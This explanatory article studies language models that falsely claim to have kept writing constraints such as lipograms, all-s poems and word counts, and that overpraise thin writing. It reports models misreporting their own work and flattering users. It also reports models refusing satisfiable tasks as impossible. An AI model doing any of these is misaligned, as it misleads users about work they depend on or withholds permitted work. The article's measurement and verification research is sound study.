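# False claims of success by language models: unmet writing constraints and overpraised text

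## Claims that do not match the text: an example and the terms

Users often give rules to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, when they request a text. They may ask the model to leave out the letter e, write exactly fifty words, or rhyme the lines ABAB. Each of these is a formal constraint, a rule about a text's form that anyone can check mechanically, without judging whether the writing is good. A text that avoids one chosen letter throughout is called a lipogram. Models sometimes break a constraint and then state that they kept it. A compliance claim is any statement that a text meets its constraint. The statement may be true or false, and the user may or may not have asked for it. A false compliance claim does more harm than the broken rule alone, because it gives the user a reason not to check the text.

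Models also overpraise text, meaning they praise it or score it more highly than informed human readers would think justified. For example, they describe vague or thin writing as deep. Agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by running programs and editing files, sometimes overclaim, meaning they report work as done when their own record shows otherwise. Whether all these false claims share a cause is an open question.

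### Poems about a haircut

The faults in writing appear together in a comment that a user posted on the web forum LessWrong in September 2024. The comment is in the discussion below Belrose and Pope's *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), an essay that argues against one reason for expecting AI systems to deceive their makers. By then the discussion had moved on to what the newest models could write, and to one test in particular.

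The test comes from Stanisław Lem's novel *The Cyberiad*, in which the robot inventor Klapaucius challenges his rival's poetry machine to write six rhymed lines about a haircut, lofty and tragic, with every word beginning with s. A blog post, *Poem of the Day (Updated)* (2005), reprints the challenge and the machine's answer in Michael Kandel's English translation. The answer opens "Seduced, shaggy Samson snored." All 22 of its words begin with s, but not all the rhymes are exact. "Sighed" and "suicide" rhyme fully, "scheming" and "seeking" nearly, and "snored" and "shorn" only loosely.

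The LessWrong user gave this challenge to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The prompt told the model that it was a prisoner in a "computer dungeon" and could go free only by solving the challenge. It also told the model to argue with itself, list the constraints and keep trying. After the user revised the prompt several times, the model wrote one poem that met the challenge. It had six lines and 34 words, all beginning with s, and rhymed in pairs ("sung" with "stung", "stolen" with "swollen"). The same response contained two more attempts, both with words that broke the rule, and the model's commentary between attempts did not mention these words. The user also listed three general faults: ChatGPT often falsely claimed to have met the all-s rule, it mistook its own rhyme scheme, and it praised vague stanzas as full of depth.

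This is a loose anecdote. The user didn't say how many poems or false claims there were. The prompt told the model to be desperate for success, which may well have led it to announce success. GPT-4o is also an old model, so its failures are poor evidence of how often current models fail. The comment is still useful because it separates faults that an experimenter can test one at a time.

A small made-up case puts all of them in view. Suppose a user asks for four lines about sailors in which every word begins with s, rhymed ABAB, so that the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. A model returns this stanza (the words that break the letter rule are in bold):

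> Silent sailors steer southwest,  
> Seeking shores, still seeking **rest**;  
> Storms surround **their** sinking ship,  
> Salt sea slowly seals **each** **lip**.

Below it, the model adds a note: "Every word begins with s, the rhyme scheme is ABAB, and the spare imagery opens onto a profound meditation on mortality."

Four of the twenty words, "rest", "their", "each" and "lip", begin with another letter. "Southwest" rhymes with "rest" and "ship" with "lip", so the scheme is AABB. Both compliance claims are therefore false. A short program could disprove the first, and checking rhyme takes a little more work because spelling is a bad guide to sound. No program can check the remark about mortality in that way, but a reader can see that the stanza, in which sailors look for land, meet a storm and drown, gives it little support.

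### The task, the report and the praise

We can ask three separate questions: did the model do the task, is its report of the task true, and does the text deserve the praise? They are easy to confuse because the answer to all three is no in the sailors stanza.

If the model's note had reported that four words break the rule and that the rhymes fall in pairs, the stanza would be just as bad, but the user would know what to fix and the answer would contain no false claim of success. The false-claim rate is the share of failed texts that the model reports as meeting the constraint. A model that fails constantly but reports every failure therefore has a rate of 0%, while a model that fails on one poem in a thousand and reports that poem as a success has a rate of 100%.

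Meeting the formal constraints is only part of doing the task, so a model can truthfully claim compliance for a text that is no use to the person who asked for it. Another participant in the LessWrong discussion gave the haircut challenge to o1-preview, a model that OpenAI had just released and that works through a problem in hidden text before it answers. In its third version, only one word, a "the", broke the rule. The participant asked it once more to fix errors, and after 14 seconds it returned Kandel's published poem. That text would pass a program that checks first letters, and a note saying that every word begins with s would be true, but the participant wanted a new poem.

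Models' reports on their own work can also be too pessimistic. Someone else in the same discussion asked for a sestina, a poem in which six end-words rotate through the stanzas in a fixed order. The model got the form right except in the envoi, the three closing lines. When pressed to fix them, it relaxed one of the constraints and more or less declared that nothing better was possible. The participant thought the fix was minor compared with what the model had already done. If so, the model admitted a real fault and then falsely claimed it could not be fixed.

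Praise is distinct from the other two, because a stanza can obey every rule and still be dull, and a fine poem can break one. Models also overpraise texts with no formal constraints and texts that other people wrote, so overpraise has to be measured separately, against the judgement of informed readers or a flaw that the experimenter has planted.

### Where the closing note comes from

A language model receives text as numbers, not letters. A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts the text into tokens, which are often whole words or parts of words, and replaces each token with a number. "Sailors" may become a single number, and that number doesn't show which letter the word begins with. Any ability the model has with spelling comes from the way words appear in its training text.

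Its basic operation is next-token prediction. Given the tokens so far, *x*₁ to *x*ₜ, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary,

P(*x*ₜ₊₁ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ),

and the software around it picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the calculation again, until the answer ends. The note under the sailors stanza arises in just the same way as the stanza. It continues a text that already contains a request for an all-s poem and a poem in reply. No separate routine counts first letters between the last line and the note, unless the model writes such a count out or runs a program to make it.

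Output of this kind can be factually wrong even when its form is correct. *On Board Vision, Hollow Words, and the End of the World*, a LessWrong post, prints the moves of a chess game that ChatGPT generated. The notation looks normal, but on move 18 Black puts a bishop on e7, a square that neither of Black's bishops could reach in one move.

Next-token prediction explains how a model can write a false note about its poem, but it leaves open whether the model, while writing the note, has some internal trace of the four words that break the rule. The haircut commenter leaned towards the view that the model has no idea whether the poem obeys the rule, and suggested that ChatGPT has a single "unconscious influence", which is token prediction. *Against LLM Reductionism* gives reasons to doubt this. Knowing that a network learned by predicting tokens doesn't tell us which computations it learned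 in order to predict them well, and there is evidence that language models can learn general algorithms and can hold and use representations of the world.

The first stage of training produces a system that continues text. To turn it into an assistant, developers add post-training, in which human or automated graders score or compare the model's answers and the training procedure makes the preferred kind more probable. The model still writes one token at a time, but with different probabilities. Post-training is probably a large part of why models end answers with a polite summary of what the answer achieved. It takes experiments to find out whether graders also reward these summaries when they are false.

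### Confabulation and its neighbours

In medicine, confabulation is a memory error in which a person produces false or distorted memories without intending to deceive anyone. It occurs with some brain injuries, some dementias, and Korsakoff syndrome, an amnesia caused by a lack of vitamin B1, typically after years of heavy drinking. People who confabulate are usually very confident, even when shown contrary evidence. Clinicians distinguish provoked confabulation, which occurs in reply to a question, from spontaneous confabulation. A language model may likewise claim to have followed a rule either when asked or without being asked, though the similarity is only in the outward pattern. Neural network researchers have also used the word for a stable pattern of activity that matches nothing the network has learned.

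An influential definition for present-day AI comes from the generative AI profile of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), guidance from the US government's standards institute. NIST uses "confabulation" for erroneous or false content that a system presents with confidence, including output that departs from the prompt or contradicts what the system wrote earlier in the same context. Under this definition, the sailors answer counts as confabulation twice, because the stanza departs from the request and the note contradicts the stanza. The definition is too broad for the present purpose because it uses one word for both the failed task and the false report, so it also covers a model that fails the task and says so.

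NIST uses "hallucination" as a colloquial name for the same thing. In everyday use it is the widest of these terms, covering anything false or unsupported that a model presents as fact, such as a court case that never took place. A model may invent a court case because it lacks the information. A false compliance claim is odder, because everything needed to check it is in the text the model has just produced, so more knowledge of the world would not help.

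On the usual account, a person lies by asserting something she believes to be false in order to make someone else believe it. The note under the stanza would therefore be a lie only if the model had, in some usable form, the information that "rest" does not begin with s, and the note served to mislead. The wording of the note can't establish either condition, but other evidence could. For example, if a model's written reasoning records that line two fails, and its answer then assures the user that every line passes, confabulation is no longer the natural description.

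A false claim can fall between a lie and an honest mistake. *On Board Vision, Hollow Words, and the End of the World* describes speakers who "weren't lying but their words were hollow", and "hollow" fits the closing note rather well, because the note reads like a report but the model may not have checked the poem before writing it. The note is also very different from the danger that Belrose and Pope discuss, in which AI systems scheme, hiding their own goals behind a show of good behaviour. A model can make a false remark about a poem without having a hidden goal, so the remark is not evidence of one.

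Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they would like to hear, such as by agreeing with their opinions, praising their work, or dropping a correct answer when they object. Because a sycophantic model's answers change with the user's wishes, one can test for it by showing a model the sailors stanza in two separate trials. In the first, the model is told that the user wrote the lines and hopes to publish them. In the second, it is told that a stranger wrote them and the user can't stand them. If the model calls the stanza "profound" only in the first trial, it is being sycophantic. If it does so in both, the more likely problem is that it can't tell thin writing from good.

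Users like to hear that a model has succeeded, so sycophancy and false claims of compliance will often occur together. They can also occur separately. If a user wrongly insists that a correct poem breaks the rule, the model may apologize and admit to a fault that isn't there. The participant who asked for the sestina found the conversation filling up with sycophantic apologies and repeated summaries of the rules, and had the impression that these got in the way of fixing the poem.

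One objection to "confabulation" is that it implies the speaker does not intend to deceive. A neurologist who uses the word knows that the patient has an injury and amnesia and is not trying to deceive anyone. Nobody has comparable knowledge about a chatbot. If post-training rewarded claims of success, it also rewarded false ones, and calling them confabulation assumes they are not deceptive, which only experiments can establish. The word also suggests that the speaker is filling a gap in memory, but the model has the whole poem in its context.

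"Lie" has the opposite problem, since it implies belief and intent without evidence of either. "False claim" is the better term for counting because it means only that a statement does not match a text. "Confabulation" can still be used in a weaker sense, for a false account without any *evident* intent to deceive. This sense describes the output and leaves open what happens inside the model. If researchers found an internal signal marking the rule as broken while the model claimed in its note to have followed it, they would have reason to drop the label for that case.

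## How false claims of compliance are measured

To count false claims, an experimenter must know whether each text meets the constraint and whether the model claims it does. These two facts give four outcomes. Each letter stands for the number of texts in its cell.

| | Model claims success | Model does not claim success |
|---|---|---|
| Text meets the constraint | *a* (true claim) | *b* (unclaimed success) |
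| Text breaks the constraint | *c* (false claim) | *d* (admission or silence) |

The pass rate is the share of all texts that meet the constraint, (*a* + *b*)/(*a* + *b* + *c* + *d*). The false-claim rate is *c*/(*c* + *d*), and the share of claims that are true is *a*/(*a* + *c*). The admission rate is the share of failed texts for which the model says it failed. If the model has to answer yes or no, the admission rate is *d*/(*c* + *d*), and the admission and false-claim rates add up to 100%. If the model may say nothing, some of the texts in *d* are silent failures, which the experimenter has to count separately.

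Suppose a model writes 100 poems under the all-s rule and 40 of them pass. When a user asks whether each poem keeps the rule, the model says yes for 38 of the 40 poems that pass and 48 of the 60 that fail. Its false-claim rate is 48/60, or 80%, and its admission rate is 20%. Of its 86 claims that a poem passes, 38, or 44%, are true.

Now suppose a later version writes better poems but has the same claiming habits, so that it still says yes about 95% of its good poems and 80% of its bad ones. If 90 of its 100 poems pass, it makes on average 85.5 true claims and 8 false ones, and about 91% of its claims are true. Its users hear far fewer falsehoods, which is a real gain, but the model is no more likely than before to admit a failure. A better writer can look more honest without being so. In general, if *p* is the pass rate, *t* the share of passing texts that the model claims as successes and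 *f* the false-claim rate, then

share of claims that are true = *pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*),

which rises with *p* even when *t* and *f* stay put.

In the same example, a model's claim of success adds little information. Because 40% of the first model's poems pass, any one poem has a 40% chance of passing before the model is asked, and a yes raises that to 44%. For the better writer, a yes raises the chance from 90% to 91%. A claim is informative only if *t* is well above *f*, and here the gap is 15 points. A model that always answers yes has no gap, so the share of its claims that are true is just its pass rate. Always answering no gives a false-claim rate of 0% but is equally useless for checking, so a false-claim rate is hard to interpret without *t*.

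Comparing two models is harder because each one fails on different texts. The better writer in the example has only ten failures. If it claims to have complied in eight of them, the 95% confidence interval for its false-claim rate runs from about 49% to 94%. With 48 false claims in 60 failures, the interval runs from about 68% to 88%. A strong model's failures are also more likely to be near misses, such as one stray word in a long poem, which is easier to overlook than four stray words in a stanza.

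### Ways of obtaining the claim

The note under the sailors stanza was an unprompted remark. Users usually see claims in this form, so the rate of false unprompted claims matters most to them. But that rate depends on how often a model comments on its work, so a terse model will look honest because it says little. The experimenter also has to decide which remarks count as claims. "Every word begins with s" clearly does, but "I tried to stick to words in s" may not, and such cases should be settled before looking at the results.

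Experimenters can get an answer about every text by asking a question such as "Does your poem keep the rule?" in the same conversation. But the model then has the request, its poem and any earlier claim of success in its context, and an answer that agrees with that claim may be the likeliest continuation. The question can also hint that something is wrong, which may lead a sycophantic model to apologize. Experimenters can tell admissions from mere apologies by also asking about poems that keep the rule, since a model that apologizes for those too is not apologizing because it found an error.

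In a fresh conversation, the model gets only the rule and the poem, with no sign of who wrote it. This tests whether the model can find a fault, separately from whether it will admit one. Suppose a model says that about 80% of its failed poems follow the rule when asked in the original conversation, and about 50% when asked in a fresh one. The original conversation then accounts for 30 percentage points, and the other 50 may come from an inability to check. The model may still miss its own errors in a fresh conversation, because whatever led it to write "rest" in an all-s poem may also lead it to overlook the word. Similarly, in *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models answered questions about medical images, and each accepted its own wrong answers more readily than other models' wrong answers, even after an adjustment for how lenient each was in general.

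Some experimenters require a yes or no answer, which rules out silence and hedging, so every text falls into one of the four cells. But a model that can't tell must still choose, and the wording of the prompt can determine its answer. One checking prompt in *UNSPECIFIC* (2026), a study of instruction following, requires "No" whenever the model is uncertain. A default of "Yes" would turn the same uncertainty into false claims. A simple safeguard is to ask both "Does the poem keep the rule?" and "Does the poem break it?", since a model that says yes to both is agreeing with the question instead of checking the poem.

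The experimenter can also ask how confident the model is that a text complies, on a scale from 0 to 9 or as a percentage. This can reveal differences that a yes or no hides, because a model may say yes to every text but give slightly lower confidence for the ones that fail. The experimenter can then measure whether stated confidence matches the actual pass rate (texts with 90% confidence should pass 90% of the time) and whether passing texts get higher numbers than failing ones. The models that *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2023) tested on reasoning questions did badly on both measures. For GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Vicuna, stated confidence differed from actual accuracy by more than 37 percentage points on average. The distribution of the numbers resembled how people express confidence, which suggests that the models were imitating people. Those models are several generations old, but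 a stated confidence is still generated text and is not guaranteed to reflect an internal estimate.

### Programs and model judges

Researchers usually check claims about formal constraints with a verifier, a program that applies fixed rules. IFEval, a widely used benchmark, has 541 prompts covering 25 types of instruction that a program can check. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) points out that a word counter can settle whether a text has fewer than 400 words, but no program can tell from a finished text whether the model followed an instruction about process, such as reading each file individually. By the same reasoning, a verifier cannot test a model's claim that it checked every line twice.

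Verifiers also make mistakes. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) audited the verifiers of an early version of the Constraint Saturation Evaluation, a benchmark that imposes many rules at once. About 10% of the failures they reported (5,733 of 55,962) were wrong or disputable, and closing notes caused 3,721 of these. For example, a model would write an essay without the letter j, then add a note that it had avoided the letter "j". The verifier read the whole response and found the j in the note. Similarly, four of the five words in the note "Every word begins with s" break the rule it describes. Closing notes accounted for 78% of GPT-5.4 Pro's lipogram failures.

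This mistake does more damage to a study of claims than to a study of skill, because the model's claims about the affected texts are true and the mistake counts them as false. If 12 of the 48 false claims in the invented example were actually true, the correct false-claim rate would be 36/48, or 75%, and the share of claims that are true would be 50/86, or 58% instead of 44%.

To solve this, Vasileva had the model put its final answer inside tags and scored only that text. Some models quoted the instruction about the tags before answering, and the program scored the quotation. This bug affected at least 7,581 results before Vasileva corrected it. Small differences in formatting caused other errors. One program split text into sentences at full stops, so it counted the "1." of a numbered list as a sentence. Another read the first character of a heading and found a "#".

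Updating the code can also break a verifier. In *ComplexIF* (2026), a benchmark of long conversations with many constraints, three reference answers stopped passing their own checks after the benchmark's team updated the code. When a verifier fails almost every model, one way to test whether it is broken is to see if any model passes. One *ComplexIF* rule asks for a 26-sentence story whose sentences begin with the letters A to Z in order. Twelve models failed it in all 369 attempts, but Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 4 times out of 31, so the rule is very hard but possible to satisfy.

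Someone has to write a verifier for every new rule, and models can do some of this work. In *AutoPyVerifier*, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026) had five models write small sets of checks for IFBench, a harder benchmark similar to IFEval. They compared the checks' verdicts on GPT-4.1's answers with the benchmark's own labels, using F1, which is high only if the checks pass most of the good answers and few of the bad ones. The first drafts scored between 25.7 and 41.1 out of 100. After a search that revised the code against labelled examples, they scored between 39.5 and 81.5. Each set had to cover the whole benchmark, which is harder than writing one check for one known rule.

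A model judge, a language model that grades the text, needs no new code for each rule. It can also check instructions such as "use a cheerful tone", which no program can check reliably. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (Su, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests how often such judges are right on 820 cases, each consisting of a writing instruction, a text and a label for whether the text meets the instruction. Each instruction combines two to ten constraints, with at least one mechanical rule, such as a word count, and at least one about tone or topic. In 391 cases the text meets the whole instruction. The researchers made the other 429 by altering an instruction so that a text that had satisfied it no longer did.

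Six models then judged the cases, using a prompt that contained one passing and one failing example. Their accuracy ranged from 54% for GPT-4o-mini to 80% for DeepSeek-R1, while someone who always answered "fails" would have scored 52%. GPT-4.1 scored 57% and leaned heavily towards approval. It wrongly failed only 2 of the 391 good texts but wrongly passed 347 of the 429 bad ones, or 81%. Su and colleagues observed that it tended to estimate word counts instead of counting. They also tried four more elaborate methods with the same model:

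| Method (all with GPT-4.1) | Bad texts it passed (of 429) | Good texts it failed (of 391) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain judge | 347 | 2 | 57% |
| Judge with an optimized step-by-step prompt | 41 | 173 | 74% |
| Three roles that debate the verdict | 117 | 60 | 78% |
| Separate verdict on each constraint, combined by a logic solver | 81 | 49 | 84% |
| The same, with generated code for the mechanical constraints | 23 | 18 | 95% |

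The optimized prompt mostly exchanged one kind of error for the other. The largest gains came from splitting the instruction into parts and counting with code. Even then, 23 bad texts got through because GPT-4.1 had to copy each text into the checking program and changed it so that it passed. The full method also depends on a capable model. GPT-4o-mini often sorted the constraints into the wrong kind and wrote poor checks, and its F1 score fell from 67 as a plain judge to 37 with the full method.

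These failing cases were made by pairing a text that followed one instruction with a slightly different instruction, so they may differ from the failures of a model that tries to follow a rule and slips. The judges also graded texts they were given, so their errors are not false claims about their own work. The study does show how a lenient judge can distort a measurement. If a judge with GPT-4.1's error rates graded the 100 invented poems, and its errors were unrelated to the writer's claims, about 89% of those claims would look true instead of 44%.

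Model judges are not always lenient. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) used GPT-5-Pro, prompted to be strict, to check whether outputs followed instructions. People rechecked 20 of the outputs, found that all 20 followed their instructions, and attributed every disagreement to the judge being too cautious. In Vasileva's audit, a model judge agreed with the verifiers on all 300 sampled checks. Newer models, different prompts and simpler questions could each explain why these results differ from those for GPT-4.1. Anyone who uses a judge has to measure how often it wrongly passes and wrongly fails labelled texts of the kind it will judge.

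### Studies that check claims about written rules

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) came close to the design in the outcome table with *LIFEBench*. They gave 26 models tasks with set lengths, from 16 to 8,192 words, and counted the words in each response. In one experiment, the models also had to end each response with its actual word count, and the prompt warned them not to repeat the target. For each text, the researchers had the requested length, the true length, and the length the model reported.

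If a model is asked for 1,000 words and writes 700, it could falsely claim compliance by reporting 1,000, admit the failure by reporting 700, or understate the shortfall by reporting 850. Zhang and colleagues found roughly the last pattern. The models ran over short limits while underestimating how much they had written, and fell short of long ones while overestimating it, so their reports were closer to the request than their texts were. One small model, GLM-4-9B-Chat, reported counts that matched the request even when its texts did not, which suggests that it assumed compliance without measuring anything. A yes-or-no question about compliance would not have distinguished these patterns.

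Zhang and colleagues note that a model that claims a short text is long enough may lack awareness of length or may be reporting deceptively. The word counts cannot show which explanation is correct.

Heo, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs estimate uncertainty well in instruction-following?*, used IFEval's verifiers to score what models said about compliance, both as a forced choice between two options and as a confidence rating from 0 to 9. They summarized the ratings with the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen compliant text gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen non-compliant one. Random guessing gives 0.5, and the models' ratings gave between 0.50 and 0.53, so they carried almost no information about whether a text kept the rule. One model gave higher average confidence to good prose that broke the rule (7.4) than to weak prose that kept it (7.0), so its confidence seems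 to have followed the quality of the writing rather than compliance.

This study tested small models from 2023 and 2024, and *LIFEBench* tested models from early 2025 or before, so neither set of results shows how often a model of late 2026 makes a false claim. Both designs would work just as well on current models.

### Why praise has no verifier

A text's characters determine its word count, but its depth depends on what a reader knows and is looking for, so two informed readers may disagree about it without either being wrong. Su and colleagues left clarity and fluency out of their test set for this reason. *Shaer* (2026), a study of computer-written Arabic poetry, makes a similar distinction. The researchers could count half-lines exactly and used a trained classifier to identify the metre, but they had three model judges and a group of human readers assess literary quality. The human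 readers did not know which system had written which poem. To measure overpraise, an experimenter needs a substitute for the verifier, and there are three main ones.

The most direct way to measure overpraise is to have several expert readers score each text without knowing who wrote it, then subtract their average from the model's score. The model and the readers must use the same scale in the same way, which takes some training with examples. If the readers' scores differ by two points on a ten-point scale, a model whose score is one point above their average on a single text has not clearly overpraised it. Experts also make mistakes, which an experimenter can measure on formal matters such as rhyme. In *Neo-Classic* (2026), experts scored 86% at validating rhyme in classical Chinese poems, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 59%.

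Planting flaws in a text lets experimenters test a model's praise without agreeing on how good the text is. The experimenter takes a sound text and damages it in a known way, for example by deleting the step on which an argument depends or by swapping in the ending of another story. The model then scores both versions in separate conversations. If the scores are the same, the model's praise did not depend on the damaged part. The comparison shows whether the model is sensitive to the flaw, but not whether its scores are at the right level. A drop from 10 to 9 shows some sensitivity, though both versions may deserve a 5. The test also requires that the damage make the text worse, and a cut sometimes improves it.

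Overpraise can also be tested with known nonsense, meaning texts constructed to have no meaning, such as grammatical sentences that a program assembles at random from abstract words. A model that calls such a text insightful is overpraising it, and no panel is needed to establish the text's quality. The prompt should ask for an ordinary opinion, because asking "Is this nonsense?" gives the answer away. Random assembly occasionally produces a sentence that means something, so the experimenter has to screen the texts first. The test also covers only an extreme case, so a model that recognizes random sentences may still call a thin but sensible poem profound.

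## Why texts break rules about letters, words and counts

A model can falsely claim to have met a constraint only if its text breaks that constraint, so the problem begins when the model writes the text. The causes are clearest for rules about letters.

### Letters inside tokens

To avoid the letter e, a language model has to distinguish tokens that contain it from those that don't. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens.

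Language models can spell many tokens correctly. *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (2025) tested how well models spell single tokens after a few worked examples, and accepted only exact answers. LLaMA3-8B spelled 94% of its tokens correctly and Amber-6.7B only 59%, but each model was tested on tokens from its own vocabulary, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Every model got the first letter right more than 94% of the time. Accuracy fell for later letters but stayed above 70% up to the fifth. The all-s rule depends on the letter that models get right most often, while a lipogram depends on every letter of every word.

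Researchers disagree about how much tokens are to blame. The usual example is "strawberry", in which even the largest models counted only two r's. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) accepts the common explanation that tokens hide the spelling, and proposes adding information about each token's first 16 bytes (for English, its first 16 letters) to the numbers that represent the token inside the model. This improved both spelling and standard benchmark results in models of 40 million to 800 million parameters, so hidden spelling evidently does hurt performance, at least in models that small. But in *CharBench* (2025), where models counted the letters in words, accuracy correlated much more strongly with how many times the letter occurred than with how the tokenizer split the word. This finding applies more to counting than to lipograms, which require no counting because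 a single forbidden letter breaks the rule.

### One word after another

Suppose a user asks for a story about the sea without the letter e. "The" and "There" are among the most likely openings, and both break the rule. The request is part of the text so far, so it lowers the probability of such words, and the model may begin "An old sailor sat on a dock with his". "Wife" and "net" fit well here, but both contain an e. "Dog" would fit both the sentence and the rule. However, the model wrote "with his" before it reached the noun, and next-token prediction doesn't require it to check that a good noun without an e is available. If it writes "wife", the word stays, because the procedure only adds tokens, whereas a person would cross it out. A model that reasons in hidden text can draft and replace words there, but it still writes its final answer from left to right.

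A small risk at each word becomes a large one over a whole text. Melcer, Gonugondla and colleagues (2024), in *Approximately Aligned Decoding*, put this in a formula. If each token has a probability *p* of breaking the rule, a text of *d* tokens keeps it with probability

(1 − *p*)^*d*.

If the chance *p* of breaking a rule at each token is 1%, a text of 200 tokens has a 13% chance of never breaking it, and that chance rises to 82% if *p* is 0.1%. The real risk varies from word to word, but this calculation shows how a model can obey a rule at nearly every step and still fail on most long texts.

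An early experiment shows how strongly ordinary English influences a model's word choices. In *Most Language Models can be Poets too* (2023), Roush, Basu and colleagues tested GPT-2 on English books written without the letter e, including Ernest Vincent Wright's novel *Gadsby* (1939). Before extra training, the model broke this rule 28.2% of the time. The rate fell to 0.5% after five rounds of training on such books, and after twenty rounds, which the researchers considered excessive, it was still 0.3%. If the 0.3% rate applies to each token, only about 55% of 200-token texts would be free of e.

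Newer models have a related problem with unusual spellings. Tuck and Verma (2025), in *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models*, tested Qwen3, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5-mini in 28 configurations on 58 Spelling Bee puzzles from the *New York Times*. Each puzzle gives seven letters, and the solver must find words of at least four letters that use only those seven and always include a specified one. The best configuration, GPT-5-mini with the largest reasoning allowance, found 68% of the accepted words, and 89% of the words it listed were correct. The best Qwen3 configuration found 23% of the accepted words, and 80% of the words it listed were correct.

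Reasoning first helped the Qwen3 models more by removing wrong words from their lists than by adding new words, so they seem to have used the extra text more for checking than for searching. The models also missed "data", "poop" and "loll" 89% to 96% of the time, though 86% to 95% of human players found them. Tuck and Verma think the models rely on how plausible a string of letters looks and so miss odd-looking words. The results fit that explanation, but the study did not test it directly.

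### Easy rules and hard rules

The broadest measurements come from Constraint Saturation Evaluation, the benchmark whose verifiers Vasileva audited. Its final version has 36 types of rule and 15 models, the strongest of them GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.7 Opus, which are no longer the newest. Each prompt asks for a short text on a topic and adds between one and twelve rules. A program discards combinations that contradict each other, and a fixed verifier checks each rule without any model judge. When a prompt contained a single rule, the average pass rates across the 15 models ranged widely:

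| Rule, given alone | Texts that passed |
|---|---|
| Write an exact number of sentences | 100% |
| Use no digits | 99% |
| Avoid one given word | 98% |
| Avoid one given letter | 47% |
| Never use the same word twice | 47% |
| Make the word count divisible by a given number | 24% |
| Include a sentence that correctly states the text's own word count | 22% |

Banning a letter rules out thousands of tokens, while banning a word rules out only a handful. The letters banned in the lipogram prompts ranked fifth to fifteenth in frequency, so banning e, the most common letter, would presumably be harder.

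Vasileva recorded where each failed lipogram first broke the rule. Excluding refusals and comments about the rule, 71% of these breaks came in the first fifth of the text, and the median was 8% of the way in. She concludes that models use the forbidden letter almost at once or not at all, instead of gradually losing track of the rule. This fits her finding that the lipogram pass rate was 47% when the rule stood alone and 45% among eight or more rules. But early first breaks would also be common if some models broke the rule throughout the text. If a text has about six breaks spread evenly at random, the first falls in the first fifth about 70% of the time. The median also varied by model and was 1% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Some of its early breaks may not be in the text proper, because the verifier read its reasoning along with its answer whenever the model left out the answer tags.

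Many failures are near misses. Each verifier gives a pass-or-fail verdict and a partial score between 0 and 1, so a 48-word text under a 50-word rule scores 0.96 but fails. Across all prompts, lipograms had an average partial score of about 99%, but only 51% passed. For the rule against repeating words, the average score was 79% and the pass rate 28%. Vasileva interprets a large gap between the two figures as a sign that a model understood the rule but could not follow it to the end. The gap also suggests that some false claims are almost true, such as "I avoided the letter k" about an essay in which only one word contains a k.

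Some responses fail because the model adds a closing note about the rule, and the note breaks it. In the benchmark's earlier version, closing notes broke 835 texts with limits on word length, 753 that had to avoid repetition and 708 whose word count had to be divisible by some number, but only 375 lipograms. For example, a 48-word text satisfies a rule that its length be divisible by six. If the model adds an eight-word note saying so, the total becomes 56 and the note is false.

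Answer tags keep most such notes out of the scored text, but in the final version 210 of the 5,267 lipogram failures were still comments such as "Constraint L1 requires no letter 'k'". Another 989 were refusals, in which the model called the task infeasible and used the forbidden letter while explaining why. Refusals account for about 90% of the lipogram failures of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro. Across all rules, about half of these two models' failures on satisfiable prompts were refusals that falsely called the task impossible. The open-weight Llama models almost never refused and instead wrote text that broke the rule.

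### Why counts fail

A writer can check a letter ban one word at a time, but a word count depends on the whole text, so the model has to work towards it from the first sentence. The procedure keeps no running total of words, and the number of tokens is a poor substitute because one word may take up several. A count of five sentences is easy to track, which fits the perfect score for sentence counts in the table. To write exactly fifty words, the model has to track a larger total and end a sentence on the fiftieth.

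The rule with the lowest score in the table requires the text to include "This text contains exactly N words" with the right number. If the model puts this sentence early, it has to choose N before writing the rest and then make the total match. If it puts the sentence at the end, it has to count what it has written, including the sentence itself.

*CTGBench*, a Stanford student project by Weng, Weng and Cheng, compared the two kinds of rule directly. Its prompts set rules for each word or token (start every word with "a"), rules for the whole text (exactly 20 words), or one of each. Averaged over five models, texts followed the word-level rules 60% of the time, the whole-text rules 24% and the combinations 15%. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with 76%, 45% and 25%. Responses were limited to 512 tokens, which left little room for drafting, so the scores may understate what these models can do when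 they reason at length.

Most of the failed texts still read well. A model judge gave the failed texts an average of 2.42 out of 3 for sense and relevance, compared with 2.90 for texts that passed. When asked for a sentence in which every word ends in -ly, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote "Yearly supply naturally flows slowly, steadily, orderly, downwardly", in which only "flows" breaks the rule. Good prose is therefore weak evidence that a text follows its rule, whether a person or a model is judging it.

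More reasoning doesn't always produce the right word counts. One of Vasileva's prompts asked for seven sentences whose word counts read the same forwards and backwards. Claude 4.7 Opus drafted sentences, counted their words, noticed errors and rewrote, but its final sentences had 8, 9, 12, 20, 12, 10 and 9 words, so two of the three pairs were off by one. Llama 3.1 405B wrote three sentences, added a long one, and then repeated the first three in reverse order. The repetition guaranteed a pass because the prompt didn't forbid it, but the user would have received a strange text.

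A model that meets one word limit may miss a slightly different one. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) took the length prompts from IFEval and varied the requested number in steps of ten words. With Qwen3-8B, changing "at most 600" to "at most 610" could make many texts fail. They then wrote ten variants of every IFEval prompt, some reworded, some with an extra harmless rule and some with a different number or task, and gave credit only if a model passed all ten. GPT-5, the most reliable of the 46 models tested, scored 95.9% on the original benchmark and about 78% on this stricter test.

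### Many rules at once

Users often combine rules, and each added rule makes the others slightly harder to keep. In Constraint Saturation Evaluation, the chance that a text keeps any one of its *k* rules, averaged over models and rules, closely follows

72.0% × 0.922^(*k* − 1).

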